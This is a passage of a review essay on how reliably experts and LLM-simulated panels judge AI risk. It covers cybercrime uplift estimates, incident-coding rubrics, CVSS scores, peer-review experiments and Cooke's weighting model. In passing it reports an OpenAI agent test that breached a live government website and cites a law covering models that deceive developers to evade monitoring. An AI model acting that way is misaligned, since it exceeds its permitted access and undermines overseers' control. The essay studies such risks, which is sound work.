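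After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of benchmarks in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They consider benchmarks most useful for showing that an ability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely or harmful its use would be. They think researchers rely on expert estimates partly to make up for weak tests, which moves the uncertainty into personal judgment. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so they are partly criticizing their own team's method.

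### Language models as simulated experts

Few people understand both AI and cybercrime, and the ransomware study took weeks of their time for one scenario. So SaferAI also asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%. They also disagreed with one another less than the humans did. They sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve a harder exercise, even though they had been told that it could also solve all the easier ones.

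Lorenz and Fritz repeated both studies with panels based on two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz was also an author of the ransomware study.) A GPT-5.1 run of the ransomware study took 11 minutes and cost about $11. On the Cybench pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. SaferAI published the pilot after both models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates when their reliable training data ends), so the models are unlikely to have memorised its answers.

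GPT-5.1's agreement with Group A, the less cautious group of human experts, is weaker evidence than it looks. In an earlier SaferAI experiment, the simulated experts' estimates were closer to those of the more cautious humans. When human experts disagree this much, a simulated panel has a good chance of producing estimates close to some of theirs.

The model also affected the estimates more than the character it played. In the ransomware study, before discussion, estimates from two characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and estimates from the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Estimates from five characters played by one model are therefore closer to repeated estimates from one expert than to estimates from five experts.

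The models differed most on quantities. For the hardest exercise, the final medians for two of them were:

| Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Lorenz and Fritz give baselines of 10 attackers and 200 attempts per attacker per year, but they have probably swapped the labels, because the original study starts from 200 attackers. Either way, Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were far higher than the humans', while Claude Sonnet 4.5's had generally been lower. A correction for one model's bias could therefore make another model's estimates worse.

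To test whether the models respond to evidence, Lorenz and Fritz hid an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panels to estimate it from other systems' scores. Across three benchmarks, the GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The models had not simply memorised the scores, since their errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall Cybench results without any context. But most of their success depended on knowing the AI systems' names, which let them use what they had learned in training about how capable those systems were. The test is good evidence that language models can predict benchmark scores, but it provides little evidence about whether they can predict what criminals will do.

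Agreement between models from different companies can be misleading, because they can misread a question in the same way. The experts' worksheet gave an average ransom of $550,000 when a victim paid, and a 30% chance that a victim would pay. The question was about the amount paid, and the human panel read it that way. But in each of the two models' panels, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz made the wording clearer, all ten started close to $550,000.

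Discussion made the mistake worse in the Claude Opus panel. The one member with the right reading had estimated $575,000 for the easiest exercise. After learning that the others' estimates were much lower, it called itself an outlier and lowered its estimate to $275,000. The member with the right reading in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and correctly explained why the others' were lower. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread of estimates before discussion and the differences between models are better guides to uncertainty than the spread after discussion.

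Agreement between simulated and human experts could come from sound reasoning about the same evidence, or from the same public writing about cybercrime, which the models learned from and the experts have probably read. These comparisons can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the true answers. Controlled trials that measure how much AI helps people carry out parts of an attack would provide some of those answers, at least for current models.

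The question already has practical consequences, because in every scenario of SaferAI's study except ransomware, eight of the nine, simulated experts supplied all the estimates of AI's effect. One human expert checked those estimates for implausible values. In two of the eight scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the apparent reduction came from how they expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same.

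## Classifying AI incidents and software flaws with written rubrics

People who classify AI incidents label events that have already happened, whereas SaferAI's experts had to imagine a model and the criminals using it. People using a written rubric to classify incidents generally agree well about what went wrong but less well about how bad it was. Few studies include a question for them about what an incident means for later risk.

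### From news report to harm label

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of more than 1,500 entries, which its editors compile mostly from news reports. An editor first decides whether a report describes an *incident*, in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, or an *issue*, in which the harm has not yet happened or been discovered. The editors record allegations without judging whether they are true.

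Editors of incident databases also have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. If the editors of two databases choose differently, their coders will have different lists of incidents to label.

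The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University designed a rubric called the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy. CSET applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists four things an annotator must find before calling an event AI harm: someone or something affected, a harm that occurred or could occur, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

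For example, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A CSET annotator would probably find all four elements, since the false alarm led directly to the handcuffing. The annotator would then record the type of harm. CSET calls harm *tangible* if it involves observable injury, loss or damage. *Intangible* harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. The student was not physically injured, so the main harm was probably intangible, a loss of liberty.

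CSET tried to reduce variation between annotators by asking simple questions about the setting of each incident. For example, did it involve physical objects, which make injury more likely? Did it happen in the entertainment industry, where people expect less truthful information? Was it a developer's test under controlled conditions, which usually exposes fewer people to harm? The designers also revised the definitions and examples as they went. Two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection before publication.

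Paeth and colleagues report that the questions reduced variation but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. They don't quantify the improvement or the remaining disagreement. Because of the review process, users of the database usually see one settled label, even if the two annotators began with different ones.

CSET's definition of harm excludes many incidents. Of the incidents CSET coded, 21 of the 28 in transport and storage met the definition, as did 19 of the 35 in arts and entertainment. But those that meet it may still be trivial. CSET's 2023 framework leaves the severity and spread of harm to future versions, so two annotators can agree on every label without recording whether an incident was serious.

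### Agreement about causes and types of harm

Coders have agreed most when sorting incidents by cause. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, assigned 156 serious failures in a Microsoft service that runs AI models to four root causes. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorted 50 failures of AI systems into six classes, such as infrastructure failures and failures of safety and compliance. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents involving children by both harm and cause. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, developed a taxonomy in which coders describe each AI security incident with open-ended tags. All four teams tested agreement on a small sample.

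| Study | What coders labelled | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj | Class of failure | 20 incidents, 2 coders | Kappa 1.00 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Root cause | 31 incidents, each labelled twice | Kappa 0.89 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | 150 incidents, 2 coders | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of failure behind the harm | 150 incidents, 2 coders | Alpha 0.67 |
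| Jiao and colleagues | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | 150 incidents, 2 coders | Kappa 0.58 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Tags for all aspects of an incident | 5 incidents, 3 coders | Mean Jaccard index 0.71 |

The Jaccard index is the number of tags that coders share, divided by the total number of distinct tags they use. If two coders share five tags and each adds one that the other did not use, the index is 5/7, or 0.71. Unlike kappa and alpha, the index does not correct for chance agreement.

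The two highest figures are based on very few incidents. If the Microsoft sample had about the same mix of causes as the full set, a kappa of 0.89 means the labels differed for two of the 31 incidents, and one more difference would have lowered it to about 0.83. The engineers had also used about a fifth of the 156 incidents to refine their rulebook, so the sample probably included some of these. Perfect agreement on 20 incidents could occur even if the true agreement rate were about 86%, which would give a kappa of about 0.82. Kappas of 0.82 and 0.83 would still be good.

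Bajaj's second coder, an engineer at Meta, received only the definitions and the incident descriptions, with no examples or prior discussion. That makes the perfect score more impressive, but the engineer had written related work that Bajaj cites, so the two may think about failures in similar ways. The test covered only the class of failure. Bajaj alone labelled severity and how each failure came to light, including the labels behind the main finding, that 53% of 36 publicly documented failures set off no alert.

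Rules for difficult cases can raise agreement without identifying what mattered most. When a Microsoft failure had several causes, the engineers chose the one that appeared first in the incident summary. Almost anyone can follow that rule, but the order of a summary may have little to do with each cause's importance. Jiao and colleagues chose the failure most directly involved in the harm. For the school incident, they chose the detector's unreliability, although they write that the error was ordinary and that the incident was severe because the response did not require anyone to confirm the alarm before armed police acted.

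The coders of the child-related incidents had most trouble where the categories overlapped. For example, they found it hard to distinguish using AI in a way that violates the norms of a setting from failing to comply with governance rules. Those two labels cover 625 of the 1,331 incidents, or nearly half. Both belong to a wider group of failures in how organisations deploy and oversee AI. Confusing them would not change the finding that this group is the largest, but it could change which of the two problems a regulator tackled first.

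Missing facts also make causes harder to code. Microsoft's engineers had system logs and internal reviews, whereas coders of public incidents often have only news reports. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, therefore had annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and record the passages and reasoning behind it. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". Two annotators who disagree about such a label may both be applying the rubric correctly but guessing differently about a system they can't inspect.

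The kappas for causes are a poor guide to how well experts would agree on whether a new AI result matters. A cause lies in the past, and an investigator may already have found it. The Microsoft engineers also had a shared rulebook and only four answers to choose from. They had selected incidents of severity 2 or 2.5 on a scale from 0 (most critical) to 4, so nobody had to separate serious failures from minor ones. Someone judging a new AI result has to decide how important it is and what it implies about the future, usually without an internal review to consult.

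Coders agreed less when they had to go beyond the reported facts. Jiao and colleagues flagged a plausible worst case when reports could not confirm how much harm had occurred, and agreement on these flags was only moderate. Bieringer's three coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, which the team knew of no standard procedure for assessing. That question is the closest in these four studies to a judgment of significance, but five incidents are too few to measure agreement on it.

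### Agreement about severity

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tests whether reviewers agree on the severity of AI incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and rated each incident for 10 types of harm, using the same written criteria. Their weighted kappa was only 0.31 across the 100 ratings. It was 0.56 when they assigned the incidents to risk levels under the EU's AI Act, but that figure is very uncertain because each incident received only one such rating from each reviewer.

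The kappa of 0.31 may understate how much the reviewers agreed. Most incidents cause only a few types of harm, so many of the 100 ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale, which tends to lower kappa. Even so, the two reviewers did not agree closely, although they used a detailed rubric, had read the same reports and were not allowed to use outside knowledge.

*DisaBench* (2026) compares agreement on type and severity more cleanly, although its four annotators rated prompts for language models instead of incidents. Their alpha was 0.86 for the type of disability a prompt concerned, 0.63 for how harmful it was, and 0.43 to 0.56 for different aspects of severity. Much of the disagreement was about how to use the scale, since one annotator's median harm rating was 2 and another's was 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. But averaging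 many prompts into a category can hide disagreements about individual prompts, so the annotators might still have chosen different prompts as the worst cases.

For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) also had several people record the severity of incidents, but they report how well those people agreed only on whether each incident fitted a defined question. One question covered injuries and property damage involving self-driving vehicles, and the other covered chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots, so coders can disagree about whether to count an incident even before they judge its severity. In the same project's survey of 44 people who work on AI risk, 28 gave the highest possible score to the need for better ways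 of estimating severity.

Language models now do much of this coding, because there are too many incidents for people to rate. In Mengesha's study, Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with one another, with average kappas of 0.69 and 0.81. One pairing in the chatbot test had a perfect kappa, and the team suspected that the person had seen the model's labels. Without that pairing, the average would be about 0.75. Bieringer and colleagues had less success with ChatGPT, whose agreement with their coders was about 0.55, compared with 0.71 among the coders themselves.

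MIT tested eight models against the labels that its two reviewers settled on after discussion. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which now rates 13 types of harm on five levels, describes its model's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to agreement between two independent experts. That is a low standard for severity, where the two reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.31. A consensus is also easier to match than one person's ratings, because discussion removes some of each person's mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that beat 0.31 most clearly, but it was also the least consistent of the eight. It gave the same answer on repeated runs only 69% of the time, on average across the five classification tasks, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6.

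Other researchers already use the tracker's ratings as data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 44,940 severity entries for 1,498 incidents. A pilot with 10 incidents can't establish how accurate those entries are, and errors that a model makes repeatedly would not average out in a larger dataset.

### Scoring software flaws

Since 2005, security staff have rated the severity of software flaws with a rubric called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the user answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over the internet and how much damage would result. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium severity and those from 7.0 to 8.9 as high.

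Small differences in the answers can change the severity level. For example, a cross-site scripting flaw lets an attacker use a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. Two people rating such a flaw may agree that anyone on the internet can easily exploit it and that the damage would be limited, but disagree about whether the victim has to do something first, such as click a link, and whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw.

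| | Damage stays in the flawed part | Damage spreads to other parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim must do something** | 5.4 (medium) | 6.1 (medium) |
| **Victim need not do anything** | 6.5 (medium) | 7.2 (high) |

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a rubric for rating the severity of software flaws. They answered several of its questions inconsistently, including how an attacker would reach the flaw. The flaws were of common types that security staff often encounter, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

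Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. This is a rare direct measurement of occasion noise, because the flaws had not changed. But the 68% counts people who changed any rating, so individual scores may have changed much less often. For example, if each person had rescored four flaws, and each score had a one-in-four chance of moving to another level, about 68% of people would have changed at least one.

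About 85% of the original participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Those views are compatible because a rough score can help a company decide which of several hundred flaws to fix first, and one error rarely matters much.

### Do rubrics make judgments more reliable?

The CVSS study shows that professionals can disagree even with a detailed, familiar rubric, but it doesn't show whether they would disagree more without one. To find out, researchers could give a rubric to a random half of a group of experts, have everyone rate the same incidents independently, and compare agreement within each half. Comparing existing studies is a poor substitute because their coders labelled different things. MIT's reviewers agreed poorly even though they had detailed criteria and Bajaj's second coder, who agreed perfectly, had only brief definitions, but the reviewers were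 rating severity and the coder was labelling causes.

MIT tested language models before and after clarifying the instructions. With the original instructions, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers' consensus on EU risk levels less often than would be expected by chance. MIT had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning, especially where their answers differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications. With all five added, Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus at least as well as the two reviewers agreed with each other.

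This is good evidence that the wording of a rubric can affect ratings, but weaker evidence that clearer rubrics improve reliability in general. MIT developed and tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so they may work less well on others. MIT plans to check the revised instructions on separate incidents. It did not test whether the clarifications would also help two people agree.

*PluriHarms* (2026) suggests that written descriptions of each level might help most with prompts of intermediate to high harm. Its participants rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100 with only two examples to guide them, a question about the weather at 0 and one about trafficking children at 100. They disagreed more about prompts of intermediate to high harm than about milder ones. Descriptions of the middle levels would probably have brought the ratings closer together. But the researchers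 had told participants to rely on their own values, and a rubric that imposed one set of values would have hidden disagreements that a policymaker might need to know about.

A rubric can also raise agreement by leaving out whatever people disagree about. If coders had to call an incident significant when it killed someone or cost more than $1 million, and routine otherwise, they would agree almost every time. But they would call the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare statistics site routine, although the main reason for concern was what such an agent might do elsewhere. CSET's questions would not settle whether the breach was significant either. It began in a developer's test, which usually makes harm less likely, but the test reached a live government website, which was part of why it was alarming.

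Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that legal definitions differ on whether harm must already have happened. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" mostly covers harm that has occurred, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which nobody has been hurt, including a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Two officials could easily agree on whether somebody died, but to apply the Californian rule they would have to decide what counts as a material increase in catastrophic risk, which is a judgment about significance. The broader definition can catch an important warning sign that the EU's would miss, but officials will probably agree less often about how to apply it.

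New kinds of events are especially likely to fall outside a rubric, because its designers can only write categories for what they expect. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would put most current incidents under "other". Coders might agree perfectly on that label but learn almost nothing about the incidents from it. Designers can add categories, as MIT did for psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation, but frequent changes make it harder to compare incidents over time. MIT's scale rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

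Rubrics are still worth using despite these problems. CVSS users could see which questions they disagreed about, which is more useful than knowing only that one person called a flaw "medium" and another "high". A study of significance judgments could keep this advantage by having experts first code the facts of an event with a rubric, then state separately how much the event changed their estimate of a later risk and why. If they agreed about the facts but not about the change, the organisers would know that a stricter definition of harm was unlikely to help.

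## What combining several experts' judgments achieves

Many disagreements remain even when experts use a rubric, so organisers often ask several experts and combine their answers. SaferAI did this in the last step of the IDEA protocol, and Delphi studies do it with their final ratings. A combined rating is usually more repeatable than one person's, but it can still be wrong, because averaging reduces only the errors that the experts do not share.

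### The Spearman-Brown formula

Suppose several experts score the same list of AI results for significance. Each score has a part that all the experts have in common, with variance C across the list, and an individual error with variance E. The reliability of one expert's scores is the common part's share of the total:

r = C / (C + E)

This is the basic intraclass correlation, and it is also the correlation to expect between two experts' scores. If the individual errors of k experts are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average has an error variance of only E/k. The common part does not shrink. The reliability of the average is therefore:

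C / (C + E/k) = kC / (kC + E)

Dividing the top and bottom by C + E turns this into kr / (kr + 1 − r), which people usually write as:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the formula in 1910 to predict how much more reliable an exam becomes with more questions.

| Reliability of one expert | 3 experts | 5 experts | 10 experts | 20 experts | Experts needed for 0.8 |
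|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 4 |

If one expert's reliability is 0.3, a panel of ten reaches about 0.81, and another ten experts add less than 0.1.

Ellis and Sijtsma (2024) show in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* that an exam's reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives if its questions are a random draw from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated. These conditions are less strict than those in the usual textbook derivation, which assumes that all raters are equally reliable and measure the same thing. By the same reasoning, the experts on a panel need not be equally reliable. But in Ellis and Sijtsma's simulations, the formula sometimes overestimated the reliability of short tests that mixed several abilities, so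 a small panel that mixes biologists with security specialists may gain less than the table suggests.

### Why shared errors survive averaging

The more serious assumption is that the experts' errors are uncorrelated. The common part of their scores includes shared errors as well as shared knowledge. If they have all read the same misleading account of a benchmark, the resulting mistake is in every score and remains in the average.

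For example, suppose the variance in one expert's scores is 20% truth, 10% mistakes that all the experts share and 70% individual error. Two experts' scores then correlate at 0.3, so the formula gives a panel of ten a reliability of 0.81. But truth accounts for only 54% of the variance in the panel's average. With a thousand experts, reliability exceeds 0.99 and truth still accounts for only 67%. A second panel of that size with the same shared mistakes would give almost the same scores.

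Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the number for a panel of n voters whose votes have an average correlation of γ because of shared causes:

effective panel size = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

As the panel grows, this approaches 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

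Researchers can measure correlated errors in language models by giving them questions with known answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did this with ten models that judged 1,133 pairs of AI responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten were worth only 3.51 independent judges, even when unanimous. Using models from different families did not solve the problem. Nobody has comparable figures for human experts on AI risk, but these experts read many of the same papers and often know one another's views. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment which found that when members of a crowd can see one another's predictions, the predictions become more alike and the crowd's accuracy can fall.

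### When two committees judged the same papers

Two experiments at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested how repeatable a panel's judgment of AI research is. In 2014 the organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Each paper normally had at least three reviewers and an area chair, who oversaw the reviews and helped make the final decision.

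The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found about the same level of disagreement.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Conflicts expected if both committees had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
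| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepted | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Kappa, calculated from the published counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

So if a different committee had judged the papers, about half of the accepted list would have changed. The 23.0% figure slightly understates disagreement, because it counts 118 papers as agreements when their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves these papers out and gets 26.6%.

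Many of the conflicts were about borderline papers. When the organisers showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews, they said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and preferred the other committee's in 7%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Unanimity within one panel therefore doesn't guarantee that a second panel would agree.

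The 2014 data can also be used to test the Spearman-Brown formula. After adjusting for how harsh each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half the variance in scores was common to a paper's reviewers and half was personal opinion, which gives one reviewer a reliability of 0.5. With three reviewers per committee, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the committees' average scores. The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for two single reviewers.

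Working backwards from 0.55 gives a reliability of about 0.29 for a single reviewer. Huang makes the same calculation for 2021 and gets 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if it had three. The reviewers of a paper thus seem to agree more with one another than with an outside reviewer. They probably influence one another, since they discuss the paper before the decision. Huang found a similar gap with a model fitted to reviews from ICLR, another AI conference. For committees of four, the model predicted conflicts on 21.9% of papers, compared with 26.6% in the experiment. Unpredictable decisions by area chairs could also explain that gap.

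An institute that wants to know how reliable its panel is therefore needs a second panel that has had no contact with the first.

### What the committees thought was important

Committees accept or reject a paper based on its correctness and clarity as well as its importance. Three other judgments in the experiments relate more closely to importance, and the committees agreed less on all three than on acceptance.

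In 2021 the conference highlighted its most interesting papers with talks, choosing them partly for their appeal to a broad audience. Across all the pairs of committees, one set chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but they had only three in common. Kappa for these choices, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.08. In 26 of the 54 cases where a committee chose a paper for a talk, the other committee rejected it.

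Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics review, for reasons such as privacy, security or potential misuse. The counts of flagged papers were 23 and 22, again with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the small overlap to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag. These flags are the closest thing in either experiment to a judgment of whether a new AI result is dangerous, though most of the listed concerns, such as discrimination and research integrity, have little to do with catastrophic risk.

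In 2014 reviewers said whether each paper might have a major impact or was unlikely to have much. The committees' average answers correlated at only 0.27, about half the correlation for quality. If each average came from three reviewers, one reviewer's reliability was about 0.11, and a panel would need 33 such reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.8. Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review*, found a similarly low correlation of 0.16 between the scores that pairs of reviewers gave for the impact of abstracts at a neuroscience conference. At ICLR in 2023, the overall ratings that pairs of reviewers gave full papers correlated at 0.36.

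Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among accepted papers, quality scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05), and impact scores had a weak one (0.16). Accepted papers all had fairly high quality scores, which makes a correlation harder to find. But the correlation for rejected papers was also only 0.22, and the most cited of them had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a poor proxy for importance and don't measure danger, so these figures are only weak evidence about how well experts would recognise a dangerous result.

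Cortes and Lawrence also point out that if two committees both accepted the papers with the most references, they would always agree and always make the same mistakes.

No later conference appears to have repeated the full experiment. Huang instead used nine years of ICLR reviews to simulate second committees, and estimated that they would have reversed 20% to 25% of decisions. In the simulations for 2025, increasing a committee from two reviewers to four reduced the rate of conflicts from 30.3% to 24.2%. NeurIPS is running a different experiment in 2026, randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without help from a language model.

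### Cooke's classical model

An equal-weight average gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from 1991, uses test questions to decide how much weight each expert deserves. Researchers have applied it to volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and the effect of melting ice sheets on sea level. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the procedure:

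1. The organisers write "seed" questions from the experts' field, to which they know the answers and the experts do not.
2. For every question, each expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that the truth has a 95% chance of falling below.
3. The organisers score each expert for calibration and for information.
4. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off.
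5. They use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions of real interest.

The three values divide the possible answers into four bands. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall in these bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With N questions, s for the actual share in each band and p for the expected share, the organisers calculate:

T = 2N × the sum over the bands of s log(s/p)

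The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a T at least as large as the one observed. On 20 questions, an expert with 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four bands has a T of zero and a perfect score of 1. An overconfident expert with 4, 6, 6 and 4 has a T of about 12.4 and a score of 0.006.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. With w for the width of a band as a share of the whole range of plausible answers, the score for one question is:

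information = the sum over the bands of p log(p/w)

Suppose the plausible answers run from 0 to 100. An expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 provides no information and scores zero, while one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. The organisers average each expert's scores over all the questions.

Calibration usually matters far more than information, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The overconfident expert would get less than 2% of the weight even if they were three times as informative as the well-calibrated one.

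The cut-off is the value that gives the weighted combination its best score on the seed questions. This can leave much of the panel with no influence, including people whose minority view on the real question might have been correct.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights on the seed questions themselves. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that they did so in 32 of 33 professional studies. This is a weak test because the same questions determined the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison of 45 studies. It adds that the comparison measured success by calibration multiplied by information, the same quantity the method is designed to maximise.

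True out-of-sample tests are rare, since the answers to the questions of interest often remain unknown. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, a result so lopsided that it would occur about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. The ranges from performance weights were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, but less well calibrated. Testing on separate questions meets the objection about reusing questions but not the one about the measure of success, since someone planning for a catastrophe may prefer a wide range that contains the truth to a narrow one that misses it.

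Asking experts for ranges may improve their combined judgment more than weighting the experts by performance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 questions. Averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights and then taking the median was 46% better than simply averaging their medians. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%, so over two-thirds of it did not depend on those weights.

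Critics also doubt that a short test can identify the best experts. Calleo cites the objections that weights depend heavily on which seed questions the organisers choose, and that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule. Under a proper rule, experts get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten seed questions are too few. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The method needs to detect differences that small to rank several good forecasters, though not to exclude a very bad one.

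An experiment with language models supports that distinction. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal averaging and majority voting were competitive when every model on the panel was strong, but that Cooke's method had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable models. An institute that has chosen its experts carefully may therefore gain little from weighting them.

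### What could serve as test questions?

Organisers cannot base a seed question on the significance of a new AI result, because the answer will not be known until much later, if ever. Old results are also unsuitable, because any expert worth consulting already knows what became of them.

Short-term forecasts are the easiest substitute. Organisers could show experts a new result and ask what score the next model will get on a related benchmark, or how long other laboratories will take to match the result. This would test whether experts can predict a technology's progress. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on settled questions barely correlated with estimates of long-term risk, so weights based on such forecasts would probably not favour either side of the main disagreement.

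Predicting the results of unpublished experiments would be closer to the real task. Suppose a laboratory has run a controlled trial of how much a model helps novices with part of a cyberattack but has not released the findings. The organisers could show the experts the model's benchmark scores, ask them to predict the trial's result, and mark their answers the same day. The experts would be judging what a score means for people's ability to do harm. The test would still not cover whether criminals would use that ability or whether governments would respond in time.

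An expert's answers to questions about AI also tend to be right or wrong together. An expert who underestimates the general pace of progress will underestimate many benchmark scores at once, as most superforecasters did in the tournament. The classical model's calibration score counts each miss as separate evidence. In Calleo's simulations, when seed questions depended on one another, the standard test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies with related questions, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A test for AI experts would therefore need questions from several fields, such as biology, crime and regulation as well as benchmarks.

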